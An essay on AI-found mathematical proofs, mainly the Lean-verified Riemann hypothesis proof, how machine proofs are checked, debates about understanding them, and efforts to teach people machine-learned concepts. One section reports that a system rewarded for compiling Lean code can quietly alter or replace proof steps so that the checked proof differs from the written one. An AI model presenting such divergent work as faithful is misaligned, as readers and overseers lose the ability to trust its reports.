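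The third question matters because a line in a long program could redefine a symbol or add the theorem itself as an extra axiom. To rule this out, people write the statement in a short, separate file that uses only Mathlib. A tool called Comparator then checks that the long program proves exactly that statement and adds no axioms.

Kernel bugs are a realistic worry, since Lean has had one that could have let a false proof through. People can guard against this by checking the proof with several independently written kernels, because a false proof would then pass only if every kernel had a flaw that let it through.

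In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics, including 290 theorems that came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily assume it did.

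### Why people must still read the statement

Programs can largely answer the last three questions. A person has to answer the first, because no program can confirm what mathematicians mean by a theorem's name.

Buzzard gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

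People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement true and easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone wrote that for every n ≥ 3 there *exist* positive numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Setting all three to 1 proves it, because 2 ≠ 1. Every kernel would accept this proof, even though it would have nothing to do with Fermat's problem.

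Checking a statement can itself be a large job. One Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs around 5,600. When Buzzard wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the lines for the classification. He thought the strongest evidence that it was stated correctly was that a machine had proved it. A proof is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. A theorem that says every finite simple group is on a list becomes false if the list omits one, but stays true if the list includes extra groups.

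### Reading the Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function to every complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that the function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. If Riemann's hypothesis is true, the estimate for a million can't be off by more than about 550, and similar limits hold for larger numbers.

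Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis states that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0 has real part ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes these two exceptions one at a time to find out what each is for. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

The condition that s is not 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and with this convention Mathlib's definition happens to give ζ(1) ≈ −0.977. If it had given 0, the hypothesis without this condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. An early version left out the condition, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem.

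The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for *Dirichlet L-functions*, relatives of the zeta function whose terms have coefficients. One of the simplest keeps only the odd terms:

1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s)

The first factor is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0, ±9.06i, ±18.13i and so on. These zeros all have real part 0. The Lean statement excludes them by covering only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing the "less than" in its lower bound to "less than or equal to" would make the statement false.

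Together, the statements and permitted axioms take up about twenty-four lines. A specialist can read them in an afternoon but has to rely on machines for everything else.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 175,187 Lean files containing about 17 million lines, with no readable paper. Claude had also written a very long prose version of the argument, but Alpöge considered it unreadable and did not release it.

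A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof and answered Buzzard's questions. The proof used Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined long before. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two comparison tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several kernels accepted it, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. The kernels read only an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the check.

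Others repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

Few human-written proofs have ever had such strong support. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Nobody could follow the argument that turned out to be correct, but readers could follow Masullo's well enough to look for mistakes.

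Alpöge openly said he did not understand all of the proof. He chose the direction based on a simpler problem in which two ideas had worked well together, and Claude then went beyond what he understood. He had little mastery of one of the main subjects. He said that where Claude was the expert, his description of the proof paraphrased a machine-written summary that might make no sense.

### How the proof works

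*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps that lead from that estimate to the hypothesis.

They use a sum over the powers of primes. Let Λ(n) be ln p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 if n is not a prime power. Then define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y ln y + (1 + γ)y

where the sum runs over all n up to y, and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The sum measures how many prime powers there are up to y and how they are spread out, and the other terms subtract the size it should have on average. Number theorists have long known that, apart from negligible terms,

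G(y) = ln 2π + Σ y^ρ / (ρ(1 − ρ))

where this second sum runs over the zeros ρ that the hypothesis is about. Each zero contributes a wave. If ρ has real part β, its wave grows like y^β. When every β is ½, the waves together can never exceed about 0.046√y, which is 46,000 when y is a trillion.

If there were a zero at 0.8 + 100i, there would be another at 0.8 − 100i, because zeros come in mirror-image pairs. At a trillion, the wave from this pair would reach a height of about 800,000, far above the limit of 46,000. A zero in the wrong place would therefore eventually show up as an excess in the sum over primes.

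A wave goes up as well as down, so it is enough to show that sums like G never get too *large*. The proof shows this for every point in a stretch from some Y to Y^(3/2), and shows that such stretches exist arbitrarily far out. If Y is a trillion, for example, the stretch ends at a quintillion (10¹⁸), and the invented wave would rise and fall about 220 times within it. Waves from different zeros could partly cancel, so the proof uses an integral transform to isolate the effect of one zero. It follows that no zero has a real part greater than ½.

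The last step uses a symmetry. If a zero had real part 0.3, another would have real part 0.7, which the previous step excluded. So all the zeros in question have real part exactly ½.

### The hard estimate

The difficult part is proving the upper limit. The proof derives from a method that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. He constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero 20 times over at each solution, there can be at most 1,000/20 = 50 solutions, instead of at most 1,000.

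People detect repeated zeros by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, which is one reason the method had not carried over to the Riemann hypothesis. The new proof imitates repetition with a chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function (an automorphic form) into another with a different kind of symmetry. Claude suggested the chain's length, which is about √x lifts for a sum over numbers up to x. A sum up to a million therefore needs about a thousand lifts.

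To control such a chain, the proof draws on the Langlands program, a collection of theorems and conjectures that connects automorphic forms with the symmetries of equations. It also requires limits on the size of certain algebraic objects built from those symmetries. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years.

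### How much people understand so far

The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them, meaning worked out and absorbed their ideas (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He ranked a readable proof about the motion of an idealised fluid first. The second, about a more realistic fluid, is readable in a technical sense and follows an expected strategy, but still needs proper writing up. The proof about the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last.

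Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 220 times shorter than the original. Six kernels accepted this compact edition in a check that took five hours. The edition meant for readers had about 300,000 lines. The shortest version of a proof is evidently not the easiest to read, perhaps because readers need intermediate steps that a kernel doesn't.

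Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to draft a guide to the proof in the language of classical number theory. The first version had 164 pages and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two smaller estimates. It proves the smaller estimates using published theorems and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. It proves none of these hypotheses outright. Rubinstein also works through the simplest case in full.

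The atlas also locates the difficulty in the hard estimate. Its makers had two kernels check the standard steps separately, with the hard estimate as an assumption. People fully understand these steps, in that they can explain them and tell what would change in a similar case. For example, if the upper limit had been proportional to y^0.9 instead of roughly √y, the same reasoning would show only that no zero has a real part above 0.9. Nobody had published a comparable account of the hard estimate by early December.

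Some of the work resembles interpretability research more than ordinary reading. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original release, uses a trained classifier to guess which area of mathematics each file belongs to. The classifier agrees with a language model's reading of the files only about half the time. A language model wrote the map's descriptions of 746 folders, which the makers advise readers to treat as a guide, not a full count. Like labels for a network's features, these descriptions can help people decide where to look, but someone still has to check them.

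Specialists had also begun to teach one another. On 1 December the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### A proof that experts could unpack

Six weeks before Alpöge's release, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, which is that for some number θ less than 1, no zero of the zeta function has a real part greater than θ. Until then, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

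Experts worked through this proof within about two weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that they had expected any proof to need new concepts, but found that this one combined old ones in ways nobody had noticed. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who were among its first readers, had pioneered techniques used in part of the proof.

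The contrast with the Riemann proof suggests that people can absorb a machine's proof quickly if they already have its concepts. Although the Riemann proof also seems to be built largely from known theories, it needs so many of them, in such a long argument, that no single reader has the whole background. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow.

Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that, in a sense, the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker version that was proved first. If so, much of the value of the later Riemann proof must lie in its methods, and mathematicians can use those only if they understand them.

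### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

Many AI-generated results come with both a written proof for people and a Lean proof for computers. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the two proofs may contain different arguments.

They begin with an elementary example, the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x ≥ −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. Astra returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors, so the check correctly confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

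They then examined a proof that OpenAI had announced in September 2026 about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to the theorem, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. One lemma limits the size of a function in terms of the derivatives of another. The written proof needs four more derivatives of the second function than of the first, while the closest Lean version needs five.

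Both functions are sums of waves whose frequencies k lie on a two-dimensional grid. With four extra derivatives, the waves' amplitudes shrink like 1/|k|⁴, and a division in the argument weakens this to 1/|k|³. Around 2πr grid points lie at distance r from the centre, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a cruder method that needs a fifth derivative, so its lemma requires a stronger assumption, but the lemma was evidently still enough for the final theorem.

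In a second case, about the pressure of the fluid, the Lean proof reaches a different limit from the written proof, by a substantially different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check provides no assurance that the written proof is right, because a system rewarded for code that compiles can repair or replace any step. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. Prover-verifier games had a similar gap, since their reward favours solutions that are easy to check, whether or not they explain anything.

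Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the machine would have to resolve every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language. This result concerns the worst case, so people can still compare a particular proof with its translation. The researchers did this for two passages and found the work slow and delicate.

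Alpöge's release avoided the problem by having no written proof, but the problem returns as soon as someone writes one. No kernel has checked Rubinstein's guide, for example, so its readers can be sure of the theorem but not that the guide describes the proof. Having a machine translate the Lean proof into prose doesn't help by itself, because someone has to check the translation too.

### The four-colour theorem

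Mathematicians first argued about such questions fifty years ago. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They used a computer to check these arrangements, since nobody could do it by hand.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour proof meant changing the idea of proof. A traditional proof is *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and be convinced. One step of the four-colour proof relied on a computer's output. Tymoczko thought this made the proof more like an experiment and brought empirical evidence into mathematics.

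Lean resolves part of this worry. People can survey the statement and the small kernel that checks the proof, and other people can check the proof with their own kernels. But they still have to trust that the computers ran the programs correctly, and they don't survey the proof itself.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy over the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as know that it was. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He proposed judging mathematicians by how they advance human understanding, which includes more than proving theorems.

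Later work on the four-colour theorem suggests that understanding may not come with time. Mathematicians cut the number of arrangements to 633 in the 1990s, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a fully formal proof that a program could check. This work made the theorem easier to verify and even more certain, but there is still no proof that a person can survey without a computer.

### What a proof is worth

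OpenAI's Navier-Stokes announcement on 8 September 2026 revived the old argument. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether machines might soon "solve" mathematics the way people say they have solved games. Three days after the announcement, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 7,000 people signed it within a week.

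The medallists argued that solving a famous problem used to be a sign that people understood more, because it almost always required new ideas. Mathematicians then spent years giving talks on the solution, simplifying it and eventually writing textbooks. The medallists did not deny that AI can solve major problems. But they warned that if machines produce answers faster than people can do this work, the problems may be used up without anyone gaining the ideas, and mathematicians may no longer pass their knowledge on to the next generation.

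A few days earlier, Tao (2026) had described how this might happen with the Navier-Stokes problem. Whether a smooth flow can break down matters little for weather forecasts, since engineers already know how well their simulations work. The problem was valuable because work on it was likely to produce new mathematics. A solution generated mainly by AI could settle the question and ruin its value as a source of further advances.

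Thurston describes in his essay a similar case that didn't involve machines. As a young man he proved many theorems in quick succession about foliations, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years, people were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because they thought he was finishing it off. Many problems remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to learn from. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas. If one fast mathematician can drive people out of a field, machines could presumably do so more easily, though the people who left foliations did so by choice.

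In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the declaration. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what people count as understanding, and even as a proof, has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never learned, and some proofs by people are already too much for any one person to take in.

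The classification of finite simple groups supports this last point. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Probably no one has ever understood every detail at once.

But each of those articles had at least one author who understood it when it appeared and could answer questions about it. In this way, a community can understand a proof that no member understands alone. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, there were long stretches of it that nobody understood. The comparison therefore supports Nguyen's claim that one reader need not understand everything, but it doesn't support the idea that a proof is equally useful when nobody understands it.

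Nguyen also compares difficult problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge. Satellites now do this, and nobody regrets the lost skill. The comparison works well for people who only need the answer. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, for example, and they became unconditional as soon as the proof passed its checks. The comparison works less well for someone who hopes to find new mathematics in the proof.

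In a second reply in the same post, Levent Doğan of LMU Munich accepts the medallists' view of mathematics but criticises them for overlooking their own institutions. Universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for producing results efficiently. Doğan thinks the declaration should have called for a change in what mathematicians reward.

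Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes such a change in *If math is more than proof*. He wants mathematicians to give academic credit for *motivated explanations*, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation must show the reader a problem before introducing the idea that solves it. Starting with a failed attempt can help.

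An account of the Riemann proof's hard estimate in this style might begin with Stepanov's repeated zeros, show why nobody can simply copy them for whole numbers, and then introduce theta lifts. It would also have to explain why anyone would think of chaining √x of these lifts together. Alpöge found the chain's length natural once he saw it, but that doesn't show other people how to arrive at it.

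Sanderson admits that the quality of an explanation is less clear-cut than the correctness of a proof, and that no program will ever check explanations as Lean checks proofs. There is also little reward for writing explanations. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which introduces fields of research to non-specialists. Sanderson quotes him as saying that his medal made him feel freer to take on such work.

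In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao proposes an experiment in using AI to help people understand mathematics rather than to replace their understanding. He invites readers to use AI to explore arguments that rule out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of L-functions very close to 1. Proving the theorem was no longer the goal, because he had sketched a proof on his blog the day before.

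## Teaching people what a machine has found

Mathematicians who want the ideas in a machine's proof have to work most of them out themselves. In other fields, researchers have tried to isolate something a machine has learned, teach it to people and measure what they learn. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Probes had already shown that AlphaZero's network contains many human-like concepts. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

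### Finding a concept in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines its network with a search that tries out sequences of moves, called lines. In any position, the search picks one line as the best and rejects many others. The researchers assumed that an idea usually explains this choice, and that the network represents the idea as a direction in its activation space.

To find the direction, they compared a preferred line with a rejected one, move by move. Let z⁺ₜ be a layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activations after t moves of the rejected line. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation, that

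minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|, such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t

Here v·z is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the other line at every move. Minimising the total size of the weights sets most of them to zero, which leaves out irrelevant activations. The problem is *convex*, meaning that any solution no small change can improve is the best one overall, so computers can solve it reliably.

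Suppose a layer has only two activations. After the first move they are (3, 2) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the rejected one. After the second move they are (2, 1) and (1, 1.5). The first activation is higher in the preferred line after both moves, but the second is higher only after the first move. A list of zeros would satisfy the condition trivially, so let the preferred line's sum be higher by at least 1. The smallest solution is then v = (1, 0), which gives the second activation no weight.

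A real layer has thousands of activations, so a single pair of lines leaves many possible solutions. To narrow them down, the researchers added rejected lines that branched off at later moves, which gave them more conditions. For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

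They also narrowed the search to positions from AlphaZero's games for which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The stronger version had probably acquired any knowledge it had of these positions late in training.

The researchers looked for layers of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than grandmasters' games did. In the last main layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while positions from human games spanned 7,857. The raw board encodings spanned nearly the same number for both (728 and 730), so the extra variety came from the network's computation.

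### Two filters

This method produces many candidate concepts, and some are familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if they could teach it to another network. For each candidate, they found *prototypes*, positions where the weights v also separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained this student to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

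Because a weak player might improve after studying any of a strong player's moves, the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison. The students that studied prototypes learned the concept faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 self-play training steps. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

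The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and from the same number of directions in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both.

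Each filter is a proxy for something harder to measure. The student was an earlier version of the same program, so its success is weak evidence that people could learn the concept. The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with a sample of human games, and players may have had ideas that don't appear in that sample.

### Four grandmasters

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. They then studied the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which positions belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

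| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published table gives the last change as 6 points, but the scores differ by 9. The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

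On average, the players solved 0.85 more positions per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If the players improved on eight concepts and got worse on two, the changes must have varied enough to give a standard error of about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that.

It is less clear that the players improved because they learned these concepts. The researchers assigned positions to the two tests at random, so they did not deliberately put the easier ones in the second test, but chance can affect scores a lot in tests this short. The players had also just seen at least a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them counterintuitive, and may simply have started to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for moves that aren't obvious.

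The researchers controlled for general practice when they taught the networks, but describe no such control for the grandmasters. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. The difference between the groups' scores would have shown how much the concepts themselves helped. Michie's criterion for an ultra-strong learner requires such a comparison, so the study does not meet it. The study does show that the best players in the world found something in AlphaZero's play that they could use.

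### What the players could say

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king slightly. A few moves later, White could give up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together, and still have the better position. If the pawn had still been on h7, White would have been losing.

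The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four positions before the lesson and two after it. The players' written comments show that they could follow particular plans. One explained how a quiet queen move guarded two squares and prepared a later pawn advance, which the player called "not natural".

Nobody stated the concept itself, and the researchers admit that the connection between its example positions isn't obvious. They offer only a rough description, in which the player uses tactical threats to improve the long-term placement of pieces. They also calculated how the concept relates to named chess concepts, and found links with control of space and recapturing pieces.

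The grandmasters seem to have gained something like Stuart's pragmatic understanding, a skill that a person can use without being able to explain it. They could, at least sometimes, apply what they had seen to new positions, but they had no general explanation to restate or give to a student, so a student would have to study the positions too.

### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues taught by example partly because they had no words for what they were teaching. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts. People coin words, such as "doomscroll", when they often need to refer to something that would otherwise take a long description. A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations but keeps enough to be informative.

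A new word would also remind people that a machine's concept may differ from the nearest human one. In 2017 OpenAI described a unit in a language model as a "sentiment neuron" because its activation rose and fell with the sentiment of a text. Hewitt and colleagues suggest treating what the unit responds to as the machine's own version of sentiment, which probably differs systematically from ours.

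One objection is that people can already describe anything in existing words if they use enough of them. The paper accepts this but argues that long descriptions are hard to combine, while speakers who have the word "house" can easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse". That shows why a word would be convenient once people had the concept, but not how they would get the concept. The paper also accepts that people may be able to refer to something before they understand it.

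A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for every word or piece of a word that it can read. To teach the model a new word, the researchers add an embedding for it and keep the rest of the model fixed. They then write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training adjusts only the new word's embedding, so that the preferred answers become more probable. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts that don't contain the word.

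The researchers' first new word was about length. When they asked Google's Gemma to "ensure" that an answer had, for example, between 600 and 1,000 words, it never met the limits. They then replaced "ensure" with the new word, which they trained on answers that met the limits. After that, many more of Gemma's answers to new questions were long enough.

The second word was a request for varied answers. In one test, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ten random guesses would include the right number 69 per cent of the time, since 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. Without the word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even with 100 attempts it found the number only about 20 per cent of the time. With the word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more and its success rate rose sharply.

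In both cases, people taught a machine a concept they already had. Researchers used a third word to study a concept that came from the machine. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between the best and worst. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the answers it had scored lowest, so the researchers could learn a little about its standards by reading what the word produced. The effect was small, though. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, and the opposite ones averaged 3.2.

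### Asking a model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) found that a model can sometimes describe what a new word means without being trained on descriptions. They taught Gemma 3, a small model, new words for seven kinds of answer, using 2,100 examples for each. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, the model replied that such answers showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

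A model could make up such a description, so the researchers tested it by replacing the word in the prompt with the description. The table shows how far each version moved the model from its usual behaviour (0 per cent) to the behaviour in the training examples (100 per cent).

| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
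| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions were only partly the model's own. Gemma answered a questionnaire about each word, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned the answers into an instruction. For the word that produced many uses of "like", Gemini may have based the instruction only on how often "like" appeared in the answers.

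Some of the synonyms worked on language models but would probably confuse a person. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym of the new word for one-sentence answers. When the researchers then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 37 sentences to 4, even though Gemini had not learned the new word.

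"Lack" shows why this test can't measure human understanding. The test establishes that a description has the right effect on a model, but such a description can still tell people nothing. Also, most of the seven concepts were familiar ones that the researchers had picked in advance.

Hewitt and colleagues came closest to an unfamiliar concept with a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with the new word, and 28 per cent of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. The learner in this test was a model, and they report no test in which people learned a word.

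### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Experiments on Michie's third level do test people. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues used a system called Metagol, which learns explicit logical rules from examples. Participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but could apply it correctly once they had the rule Metagol had learned.

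Some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once stated. Relational concepts, which depend on how things are connected, can be like this. For example, X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of one of Y's parents. Someone who saw only a list of names and a few correct pairs might never work out this rule, but they could read it in a moment.

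The same researchers found that complex rules were harder to understand, and that unnamed terms also affected understanding. A learning program may shorten its rules by introducing an intermediate relation with a name like "p1". If p1 means "grandparent", using that word instead would help a reader who already has the concept. This gives some support to the idea that machine concepts need good words, although in this example the word already exists.

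*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* used simple two-player games to examine when such rules help and when they do harm. It proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits. A rule must be simple enough for people to learn, and applying it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. Compared with people who studied alone, those given rules inside the window did significantly better and those given rules outside it did significantly worse.

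Noughts and crosses illustrates the second limit. With five squares empty, a player who wants to force a win could consider 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of a move, a reply and another move. Checking each of the five squares for one that creates two threats at once is much quicker. But when a line already has two of their marks, most people can see how to complete it just by looking at the board. A written procedure for finding that line would slow them down, even if it were correct and they understood it.

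The second limit explains how a true and readable explanation can do harm. It depends on the learner, since a rule that saves a beginner a long search may only distract an expert. These studies used small problems and rules written in explicit symbols, so they don't show whether anyone could fit AlphaZero's concepts into the window.

### Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and the program had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Free programs of similar strength followed in 2017, and professionals began to study with them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version, reached 5,185. If the rating formula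 holds for so large a difference, the best human would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's own best move. A smaller difference meant a better decision. Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose steeply after 2016.

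They also measured originality by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. This move should come later as the records grow, but after 2016 it came earlier.

Original moves also became much better. Before AlphaGo, they averaged 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and original ones by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

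Players might have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- About 60 per cent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved.
- Players also responded better immediately after an opponent first departed from the program's preferred moves, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

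These checks are good evidence that players didn't just memorise whole sequences. But players may have memorised local patterns and reused them in new games without knowing why the patterns work. Game records contain no explanations, so they can't show how much the players understood. Hewitt and colleagues point out that people have yet to understand the general concept behind move 37.

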